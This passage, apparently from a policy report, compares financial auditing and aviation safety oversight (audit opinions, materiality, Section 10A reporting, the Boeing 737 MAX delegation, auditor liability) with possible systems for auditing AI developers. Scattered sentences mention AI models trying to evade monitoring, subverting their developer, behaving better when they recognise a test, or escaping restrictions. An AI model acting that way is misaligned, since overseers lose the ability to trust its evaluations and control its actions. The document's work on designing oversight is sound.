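| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence to give an opinion | The auditor can't tell whether the monitoring works |

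PCAOB's *AS 3105* and the international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised)*, which the regulator IRBA publishes in South Africa, cover the same three departures from a clean opinion. Under the American standard, a qualified opinion should include "except" or "exception" and may not use "subject to", which is too weak. The auditor gives all the substantive reasons in a separate paragraph immediately after the opinion. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong can't disclaim an opinion to avoid a confrontation. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator that had found dangerous behaviour couldn't merely say that it had reached no view.

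The US securities regulator, the SEC, generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts without a clean opinion. Most companies therefore correct the error or produce the missing evidence before the auditor signs, so investors rarely see the other three forms of opinion. An AI developer that received a disclaimer could still release its model, unless a law, a large customer or an insurer required a clean opinion.

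### When the auditor can't see enough

A financial auditor can give a clean opinion only after applying every procedure it considers necessary. If something prevents this, the auditor considers how much the missing evidence could affect the accounts. It may qualify its opinion if the gap touches one item, and is more likely to disclaim an opinion if the gap could affect many. When the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. A company therefore can't count on receiving only a qualified opinion if it withholds its worst records.

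Apollo Research said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot assessment. If Apollo followed the accountants' rule and judged the limits significant, it would withhold an overall opinion unless it had a good reason to give one.

The wording of a qualification also matters. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can't write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that makes the restriction itself the exception. The auditor has to say that the accounts are fair except for any corrections that the missing evidence might have shown to be necessary. Readers then know that the accounts could be wrong. An AI auditor could write:

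> In our opinion, the monitoring works as the developer describes, except for any failures we might have found in the July activity logs. We asked for these logs on 3 August and the developer declined to provide them.

A disclaimer would be blunter:

> The developer asked us to assess whether its model tried to evade monitoring during internal use. The developer chose the records we saw and did not let us draw our own sample. We do not have enough evidence to form an opinion, and we do not express one.

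An accountant who disclaims an opinion is not allowed to list the procedures it performed, because the list could distract readers from the disclaimer. For the same reason, it cannot disclaim an opinion on the whole and then give favourable opinions on individual items. This seems too strict for AI. If Apollo could settle three of its four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert the company, the public would benefit from knowing which three. But the accountants' worry is realistic, since a developer would probably publicise the three successes. An evaluator could publish partial findings in a report that begins by saying it reached no overall conclusion.

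An auditor may agree to report only on a company's balance sheet. This narrow assignment doesn't count as a scope limitation if the auditor has access to all the information underlying the balance sheet. Similarly, METR could in principle give a clean opinion on the single OpenAI training run it is assessing, provided it saw all the relevant records.

Accountants also separate missing evidence from evidence that can't exist yet. Suppose a company is defending a lawsuit. Nobody knows who will win, but the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the available evidence supports the company's estimate of the likely cost. If the company destroyed useful evidence under its record-keeping policy, or refused to hand it over, the auditor has a scope limitation. This distinction carries over well to AI. An evaluator can't know whether a model will cause a disaster next year, but it can judge whether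 present evidence supports the developer's estimate of the risk. If the developer has deleted the logs needed for that judgment, the evaluator should treat this as a scope limitation, not as uncertainty about the future.

### What counts as material

All four opinions depend on materiality. An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from a percentage, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be $10 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million. The auditor can then compare the total of the errors it has found with this figure.

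Auditors start with an error's size, but size alone doesn't determine whether the error is material. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned that even a small error can be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors likewise consider how important an item is to the company and how many parts of the accounts the error affects.

AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, partly because they have no common unit like the dollar. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses 0.1% of its agents' actions, that staff ran one biology test on an outdated model, and that three employees could copy a model they had no need to use. These findings can't be added up. Even the first is hard to weigh on its own. If the agents take 10 million actions a day and the monitoring misses 10,000 at random, it would still catch most agents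 that misbehaved repeatedly. But if an agent could choose which actions the monitoring missed, even ten misses a day could be much worse.

An evaluator and a developer could agree before the work starts that a finding is material if it could reverse a particular decision, such as whether the developer's safety policy allows a release. METR's view in November 2026 that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold would probably qualify. But a developer with a lax policy would have fewer decisions to reverse, and so fewer material findings. An auditor at the top assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would need a better definition of materiality to rule out "materially significant deception".

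### What the directors learn

The auditor's published opinion is short, but the auditor must also give a fuller account to the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the audit. American law requires the auditor to tell the committee about, among other things, the company's critical accounting policies and any alternative treatments the auditor has discussed with managers, including the effects of each and the one the auditor prefers. The auditor must also give the committee any important letters it has exchanged with managers and a list of the errors it found that the company did not correct.

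An AI developer's board would learn from similar reports, for example, that the evaluator had proposed a harsher reading of a test result than managers preferred. A list of uncorrected flaws would show directors which weaknesses the company had decided not to fix, and the next evaluator could check whether the list had grown. In financial auditing, the audit committee must also give employees a way to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Staff at OpenAI who became afraid to speak to outsiders after the dismissals of October 2026 might find such a channel safer, if the directors who received their messages were independent of managers.

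Larger listed companies in the US also get an opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. A *material weakness* is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error. If the auditor finds one, it must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. The auditor reports less serious flaws, called *significant deficiencies*, to the audit committee in writing, and these may never become public.

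Separate opinions on the result and on the process would suit AI safety claims. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but rejected the support for it. In accountants' terms, this was close to a clean opinion on the claim together with a material weakness in how the company reached it. A reader who saw only the clean opinion would have missed the more useful finding, because the same process will produce the next claim.

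### When the auditor must go to the regulator

Telling the directors doesn't help if they do nothing. Congress dealt with this in 1995 by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, sets out a sequence with short deadlines:

1. An auditor that comes across a possible illegal act works out whether it probably happened and how it could affect the accounts. It informs managers and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
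2. The auditor reports to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't dealt with it properly, and that failure would probably justify resigning or departing from the standard report.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

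Private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it says in a report to the SEC under this procedure. The SEC can penalise an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

The procedure rarely reaches the regulator. According to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the agency receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, although thousands of companies file accounts with it. The threat of a report may be prompting boards to act before the deadline, or auditors may be avoiding the conclusion that would oblige them to report.

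Suppose an evaluator inside an AI developer discovers that managers switched off a monitor for a weekend and then told a government agency that it had been running. Under a similar duty, the evaluator would have to tell the head of safety and the directors responsible for safety. If they didn't correct the false statement, the company would have one business day to tell the agency. If the company didn't, the evaluator would have to do so the next day.

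A developer's promise would not be enough to create a similar reporting duty for AI evaluators. A law would have to override the evaluator's contract, which probably treats what the evaluator learned as confidential, and give the evaluator the same protection from lawsuits that auditors have. It would also have to name an authority with staff who could understand the report. Choosing what triggers the duty is the hardest part. Section 10A concerns illegal acts, but a developer can run a badly monitored and dangerous model without breaking any law. A trigger based on immediate danger would cover such cases, though evaluators would disagree about what is dangerous more often than accountants disagree about what is illegal.

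### When an auditor leaves

Investors can also learn of trouble when an auditor leaves. The American rule on announcing a change of auditor makes it harder to hide a dispute. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to be reappointed or was dismissed. It must disclose any serious disagreement behind the change, even if it was resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. It must also disclose certain warnings that never became disagreements, for example that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it, or that it wanted to widen the audit but left before it could.

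A developer's notice on the same pattern might read:

> Our agreement with the evaluator ended on 1 March and we did not renew it. In January the evaluator told us that our records were too incomplete to support our claims about monitoring, and we disagreed. The evaluator had also asked to examine two more training runs but had not done so when the agreement ended.

For AI, the rule would have to cover every agreement that ends, including those meant to last only a few months. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by signing short agreements and letting them lapse. This would produce many routine notices, but it would also make the occasional alarming one harder to suppress.

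### Longer reports and what investors learned from them

For decades investors complained that clean reports all looked the same. The UK responded in 2013 by requiring auditors of many listed companies to describe the main risks they had dealt with. International standards later added a similar requirement, called "key audit matters", and audit reports on the largest American companies have included "critical audit matters" since 2019.

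The PCAOB defines a critical audit matter as one that the auditor reported, or had to report, to the audit committee, that relates to a material part of the accounts, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. A typical example is the value of a company the client has just bought. The auditor explains why the matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it, and points readers to the relevant part of the accounts. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one critical audit matter. An auditor can't use one as a gentler substitute for a qualified opinion.

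The evidence that these additions tell investors anything new is weak. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza, Tatum and Vulcheva, 2018) found no significant change in how the stock market reacted to audit reports after the UK reform. *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) found no sign that investors were just slow to react. It found that the risks auditors described were relevant to the companies' value, but investors seemed to know about them already.

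The reports may still change how companies behave. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash, Hoitash and Xiao, 2023) found that American companies revised the notes to their accounts that auditors had referred to. Managers who know that the auditor will point readers to a note have a reason to write it more carefully.

AI audits could do better, because outsiders know much less about a frontier developer than investors know about a listed company. An evaluator might say that its hardest judgement was whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, and describe how it had compared test behaviour with records of ordinary work. Few readers would already know that. But under the American standard, auditors aren't normally expected to reveal facts that the company hasn't published, unless those facts are needed to explain the matter. If AI evaluators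 adopted the same convention, they would probably get the same disappointing results.

### A detailed report for customers and a short one for everyone

Accountants who check technology companies' security often produce two reports from the same kind of examination. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report describes a company's systems, its controls over matters such as security and privacy, and the auditor's tests and the result of each. It is meant for customers and others who know enough to interpret it, and companies usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report gives the public the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

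Brundage and colleagues similarly propose full and summarised AI audit reports. A hospital or an insurer could read an evaluator's detailed findings under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would see the opinion. This would serve many more readers than METR and Redwood Research's private 61-page review of OpenAI's monitoring.

However, a detailed report doesn't guarantee that the work behind it is genuine. The start-up Delve sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of producing false evidence of customers' compliance and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve disputed the claims and attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). The accusation remains unproven, and nobody can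 tell how widespread such practices are (Mondaq, *The Delve Scandal*).

The profession's own concern about SOC 2 reports is better documented. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes a warning from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose members review one another's firms. The AICPA was concerned about firms that gave different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, which suggests that the firms hadn't considered each client's risks. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, said some firms were relying too much on outside software platforms.

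A customer could easily miss this, because a copied report looks normal unless someone compares it with the original. The AICPA now tells reviewers that checking one file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly fast work, they may select about five SOC 2 jobs from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Even so, Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a commercial blog post, points out that a new firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work.

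Most frontier AI evaluators are new too, so anyone who reviews their work should start with their first reports.

### Criteria, speed and people outside the company

A financial auditor's opinion has a precise meaning because the auditor checks the accounts against detailed accounting rules that the company didn't write. Most AI safety claims have no equivalent rules, so AI auditors often have to measure a developer against its own policy. A clean opinion then means that the company kept its promises, which could be easy if it promised very little. Until there are common criteria, an AI audit report needs to state those promises next to the opinion and say whether the evaluator thinks they are good enough.

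Annual accounts also cover a period that has ended, so a company's sales for 2025 don't change while the auditor is checking them. If the auditor learns of an important event after finishing the work but before issuing the report, it has to do more work on that event. But a frontier developer might change its safeguards several times between those two points. Brundage and colleagues would use different methods for different parts of the company. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters in depth, such as how managers make decisions. They would do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes fastest.

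The audience is the part of financial reporting that carries over least to AI. Financial auditors judge materiality mainly by what investors care about, and report illegal acts to the SEC only when these affect the accounts. If an auditor issues a disclaimer, meaning it lacked the evidence to give an opinion, investors can sell their shares. But a disclaimer about an AI system protects someone whose hospital could be hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack only if it leads somebody else to act, for example by delaying the system's release until the auditor has seen the missing evidence.

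## How does aviation check and report on safety, and what carries over to AI?

An AI evaluator that lacks evidence can report that, but somebody else has to act on the report. In aviation, government regulators must approve a new airliner's design before it enters passenger service, and they can ground the whole fleet later. Other organisations audit airlines, check how well governments regulate them, and investigate crashes.

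### Employees who act for the regulator

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies an aircraft's design, then the manufacturer's ability to build it, and finally each finished aircraft (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. These employees know the product better than outside inspectors could, and the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything.

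The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing employees acted for the FAA. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, set up in 2005, it authorises a company, which then chooses and manages the FAA's representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives and paid their salaries. About 45 FAA staff oversaw them, including 24 engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer.

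The programme was supposed to leave routine work to the company and keep new or dangerous features with the FAA. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

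Some of Boeing's representatives had known about parts of the problem for years:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the test told the FAA.
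- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's notes warned that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS.
- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't deal with the concern properly, and the representative didn't pass it on to the FAA.

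In DeAngelo's terms, Boeing's representatives were good at discovering problems but bad at reporting them. Some of this silence was within the rules, because the FAA mainly required representatives to confirm that the aircraft complied with regulations, not to pass on everything that mattered. Boeing had also put managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, which left the agency with fewer questions to answer but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach anyone outside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

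The FAA also made mistakes. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. FAA managers had also overruled the agency's specialists on other Boeing safety questions.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is sometimes prosecutorial. But an international group of aviation regulators reached similar conclusions about how much the FAA had delegated and how poorly information reached it.

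### What Congress changed, and what it missed

A law passed in December 2020 tried to make the representatives less dependent on their employer. According to Elias's summary, the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer nominates. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about safety-critical features, including the ways automated systems can fail, and update that information as they learn more. A company that hides such information faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or more than $1 million every half hour. The law also stops the FAA from giving its staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

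Supervisors at airliner manufacturers now break the law if they interfere with a representative's work. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or as giving the representative other duties that conflict with the role. A representative who experiences interference reports it to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the FAA the result. This creates a record, but the employer learns of the complaint before the regulator does.

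The law also required an outside review, and its terms would suit AI well. A panel of 24 people, including airline, union and NASA representatives, could read manufacturers' confidential records and interview their staff if most members agreed. At least ten members had to endorse each finding, and at least 18 had to endorse each recommendation. Members who disagreed could attach their views to the report. The FAA had to publish the report within five days and publicly explain its reasons for rejecting any recommendation it did not accept.

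According to its February 2024 report on the FAA's website, the panel conducted more than 250 interviews, and some of Boeing's own representatives questioned whether they could raise concerns without retaliation. Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) says that retaliation remained possible through salaries and layoff rankings. A disappointing pay rise is unlikely to count as "blatant or egregious", so the ban on interference might never catch it. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing.

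The panel's report appeared weeks after a section of fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In a Boeing employee survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

### How Boeing got its powers back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It returned this power in stages. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years after seeing improvement in most of the areas it reviewed, as AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports. That September the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some finished aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight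 months, the FAA (2026) found similar production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all of the certificates again.

Alternating weeks gave the FAA data to compare, which is better than trusting a promise to improve. But the comparison covered only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so checking a finished aircraft against it would not have revealed that the software was dangerous. Eight months of good production data are weak evidence of whether a representative would now tell the FAA about a worrying simulator test.

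A government with few AI specialists might copy this system and let a developer's safety staff certify models on its behalf. Those staff would know things that no visiting evaluator could discover in six weeks. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors instead because they distrust companies "checking their own homework", and the 737 MAX case supports their view. If a government did delegate, each representative would need to be able to contact the regulator directly and have a duty to report serious doubts, even when the model met every written requirement. The regulator should also have a say over their dismissal and pay, and would still need enough specialists of its own to understand their reports.

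It could borrow the alternating weeks too. Outside evaluators and the developer's staff could take turns assessing successive versions of a model during training. If the outsiders kept finding more problems, the regulator would know not to rely on the staff's assessments.

### Audits of airlines

Airlines used to send auditors to inspect one another before selling seats on each other's flights, so a popular partner might receive many near-identical visits a year. In 2003 their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), introduced a common audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors check how an airline manages flying, maintenance, cabin crew, cargo, ground handling and security against hundreds of shared standards. The airline must correct every breach of a mandatory standard before IATA lists the airline on a public register. Airlines normally have to repeat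 the audit every two years, and they can't join IATA without one.

For most of IOSA's history, each airline chose and paid its own auditor from several firms that IATA had accredited. IATA has been moving to a version that focuses on each airline's main risks and gives IATA more control over how auditors are assigned. Airlines still pay for their audits, and IATA, which depends on airlines for its income, still runs the programme.

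The public can see whether an airline is on the register, but the airline owns the detailed report. Other airlines and regulators can read it with the airline's permission. Technology companies share confidential security reports with customers in a similar way, but airlines have an unusually strong reason to read a partner's report carefully, because their own passengers may be on the partner's aircraft.

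IATA regularly reports that registered airlines have fewer accidents. Well-run airlines are more likely to join, so the difference doesn't show how much the audits help.

AI developers could set up a similar register through the Frontier Model Forum. It would spare evaluators from negotiating basic standards with each company, but the pressure to be strict would have to come from elsewhere, because developers compete with one another and rarely rely on rivals to serve their customers. Cloud providers that resell models, or hospitals that build services on them, are more like an airline choosing a partner. A register would be more useful if those customers could demand the full report and refuse to buy without it.

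### Audits of governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has audited governments since 1999. Its audits check whether a government issues licences properly, which an audit of an airline can't establish. The auditors work through several hundred questions on subjects including a country's laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations. The main score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, so a country with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70%.

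ICAO publishes the scores, with a breakdown by subject, and gives other governments more detail. Each question counts equally, so a country could score 95% while lacking a crucial power, such as the right to ground an unsafe airline. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, for problems that pose an immediate risk. It publishes the warning if the government doesn't resolve the problem.

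Other governments can act on ICAO's audit findings, though ICAO itself can't fine a country or close its airports. In 2015, after ICAO's auditors found serious problems with how Thailand licensed airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand had to recheck its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

An equivalent for AI would audit the bodies that oversee AI auditors. A British customer relying on an audit of an American developer would benefit from knowing whether anyone competent had inspected the auditor. The governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could start by reviewing one another's institutes and publishing the scores. Without a treaty like ICAO's, these reviews would require each government's consent. They would also need a penalty comparable to the threat of lost flights, such as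 refusing to accept audits from countries with poor oversight.

### Investigators with a right to the evidence

After a serious aviation accident, the country where it happened leads an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can send representatives, who may examine the wreckage, question witnesses and see the relevant documents. The lead investigator must have unrestricted access to the evidence. The investigators should publish a final report, within a year if possible.

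In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the NTSB blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the problem during certification, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

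The NTSB needs the manufacturer's help to understand a complicated aircraft, so it lets the manufacturer join the investigation and supply engineers. In return, the manufacturer must not publish its own version of events while the investigation continues. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. In June 2024 the NTSB found that Boeing had shared information about the Alaska Airlines investigation with journalists. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the evidence, but Boeing still had to answer the NTSB's questions.

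AI investigators have no powers comparable to the NTSB's. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. With such powers, they could have demanded the training records, interviewed whomever they wanted, and examined the developer's response, which their agreement with OpenAI left out.

A legal right to evidence helps only if the evidence exists. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the Alaska Airlines panel and refitted it without the bolts that held it in place, but Boeing had no record of the removal. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the sounds of the accident because it kept only two hours of audio. Airliners carry recorders because regulators require them, and regulators have lengthened the recording time as investigators learned what they were missing. A law giving AI investigators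 access to logs would therefore need to specify which logs developers must keep and for how long.

### Disagreement in an appendix

Before publishing a report, Annex 13 investigators send a draft to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators can change the report in response. If they don't accept a comment, the country that made it can ask them to attach it to the published report. A manufacturer usually comments through its own government.

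The aviation rule would give AI reports a simple alternative to negotiating the wording in private. Readers of the Hugging Face report can't tell where OpenAI's comments affected it. Under the aviation rule, the investigators would make the corrections they accepted and print OpenAI's remaining objections at the back. Readers could judge both versions, and the company would have less reason to dispute the wording. The developer would still need a separate process for removing dangerous details.

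The rule failed after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 without properly including the American comments, so the NTSB published them itself. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part, but thought that a collision with an object, probably a bird, had damaged the sensor, while Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault. The NTSB also wanted the report to cover the crew's actions in more detail. Readers knew that these comments came from the country that had built the aircraft, and could take that into account.

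### Keeping investigations out of court

American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident report in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use many of the facts that investigators collected, and can gather their own evidence. Annex 13 also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. People are likely to speak more openly if their words won't be used in a claim against them or their employer.

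This protection suits an AI accident investigation better than an audit. Investigators explain a past failure mainly to prevent another one. An auditor tells customers that they can rely on a claim, and a customer who is misled needs the report as evidence of what the auditor promised.

### Reporting a mistake before it causes a crash

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

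The FAA then set up a system for reporting such incidents, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its staff removed names and other identifying details before sharing what they learned. NASA still runs the system, and the FAA pays for it.

Pilots also get limited immunity, which gives them a reason to report honest mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't normally impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots who turn out to be unqualified. A pilot also loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

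The Lion Air crash shows how much one omission from a report can matter. The day before, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, helped them regain control by telling them to switch off the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know how the previous one had regained control.

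Engineers at AI developers also see near misses, such as an agent that escapes its restrictions but does no damage, or a monitor that was off without anyone noticing. A neutral body could collect reports of these from every developer, remove the identifying details and warn the others. There are only a few frontier developers, so a description of an unusual training run could identify the company and the engineer even with names removed. The body might have to wait until it could combine several reports, which would delay the warning.

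NASA's system protects pilots from the regulator. Immunity from a government fine wouldn't help staff at AI developers, who have more to fear from their employer, especially since OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. They would need a law that let them send confidential information to the reporting body and stopped the company from firing them for it.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing, bend a real one until it breaks, and compare the result with a detailed standard. AI evaluators have no accepted test that shows a model won't work against its developer, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave better when it recognises a test. Aviation standards are weaker where the technology is new. Elias notes that the FAA often writes special conditions for novel features that its ordinary rules don't cover, increasingly for software and automation.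 Nearly everything about a frontier model would need special conditions. Even mature rules can miss a critical feature, since Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations.

Aviation regulators can also stop a dangerous product almost everywhere. China, the European Union, Canada and then the US grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and it stayed out of service in the US for 20 months. A government could order an AI developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

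Air crashes are also hard to miss. They leave wreckage, recordings and a list of victims, and two similar crashes within five months led investigators to a common cause. If an AI model helps a criminal plan an attack or slowly corrupts a company's research, its role may go unnoticed, so a lack of known accidents would be weak evidence of safety. Even in aviation, a lack of accidents can mislead. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, with more than ten million flights a year, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this success had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

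## Who is liable when an audit is wrong?

A company that hires a careless auditor can usually sue it for breach of contract or negligence. For example, if the auditor misses an employee's theft that ordinary checks would have caught, the company can claim the money it lost after the audit. Outsiders have a harder time suing, although an external audit is meant for them. Lenders, investors and customers may rely on a report without a contract with the auditor, and a faulty product may injure people who have never heard of the audit.

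The client's right to sue does little to help these outsiders if the client misled the auditor. An AI developer that hid bad test results from its evaluator is unlikely to sue the evaluator for missing them.

### The rubber importer's balance sheet

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of just over $1 million. In fact Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had written more than $700,000 of invented sales into the ledger, and nobody at the accounting firm checked the entry against the journal, which contained nothing to support it. The auditors supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet. A finance company called Ultramares saw one, lent Stern money and lost much of it.

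A jury awarded Ultramares about $188,000 for the auditors' negligence. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that the evidence showed negligence but overturned the award. The auditors had known that lenders would see the balance sheet, but not which lenders or how much they would lend. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that if strangers could sue over a careless mistake, accountants might face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

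Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to certify the weight for a particular buyer. The weighers certified the wrong weight and had to compensate the buyer. The purpose of their work was to inform the buyer, whereas Stern's auditors were working mainly for Stern.

The court let Ultramares pursue a separate claim for fraud, which Cardozo said includes claiming to know something one doesn't. Under that rule, an AI evaluator that said it had examined a developer's activity logs without opening them could be liable even to strangers.

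### Which outsiders can sue

American states have since disagreed about how far to extend the right to sue for negligence. The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) compares their rules. The table adds the British rule and applies each to a hospital that reads an audit report before buying an AI model and loses money because the report was wrong.

| Rule | Who can sue a careless auditor | Can the hospital sue? |
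|---|---|---|
| New York | A party whose reliance the auditor knew about and acknowledged through its own conduct | Only if the auditor had dealt with the hospital, or something close to that |
| The Restatement, a summary of US law that many courts follow | A limited group that the auditor meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide, in a particular kind of transaction | Yes, if the auditor knew the developer wanted the report for selling the model to hospitals |
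| New Jersey, 1983 | Anyone the auditor should have expected to get the report from the client for a proper business purpose | Probably, if the developer supplied the report |
| United Kingdom | Normally the company, and its shareholders as a group | Probably not, unless the auditor knew the hospital would rely on the report for this purchase |

The Restatement rule depends on what the auditor knows when it takes the job. If a company tells its auditor that it needs an audit to get a $50,000 bank loan, a bank that lends the money can sue over a careless report, even if the auditor never learned the bank's name. But if the company asks for an ordinary annual audit and later shows it to a bank, the bank has no claim, even though auditors know that companies do this.

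California adopted the Restatement rule in *Bily*. Investors in Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, lost their money when the company went bankrupt in 1983, seven months after a clean audit. Osborne had reported a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert calculated that it had actually lost more than $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim. It reasoned that the client prepares the accounts and decides who sees the report, but the auditor may be the only one left with money after a bankruptcy. It added that investors can do their own checks or bargain for protection, and that wider liability would probably make audits scarcer and more expensive without making them more accurate.

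In 1983, New Jersey's highest court expected liability to make auditors more careful, and thought they could buy insurance and pass the cost on to clients. Few states followed the court.

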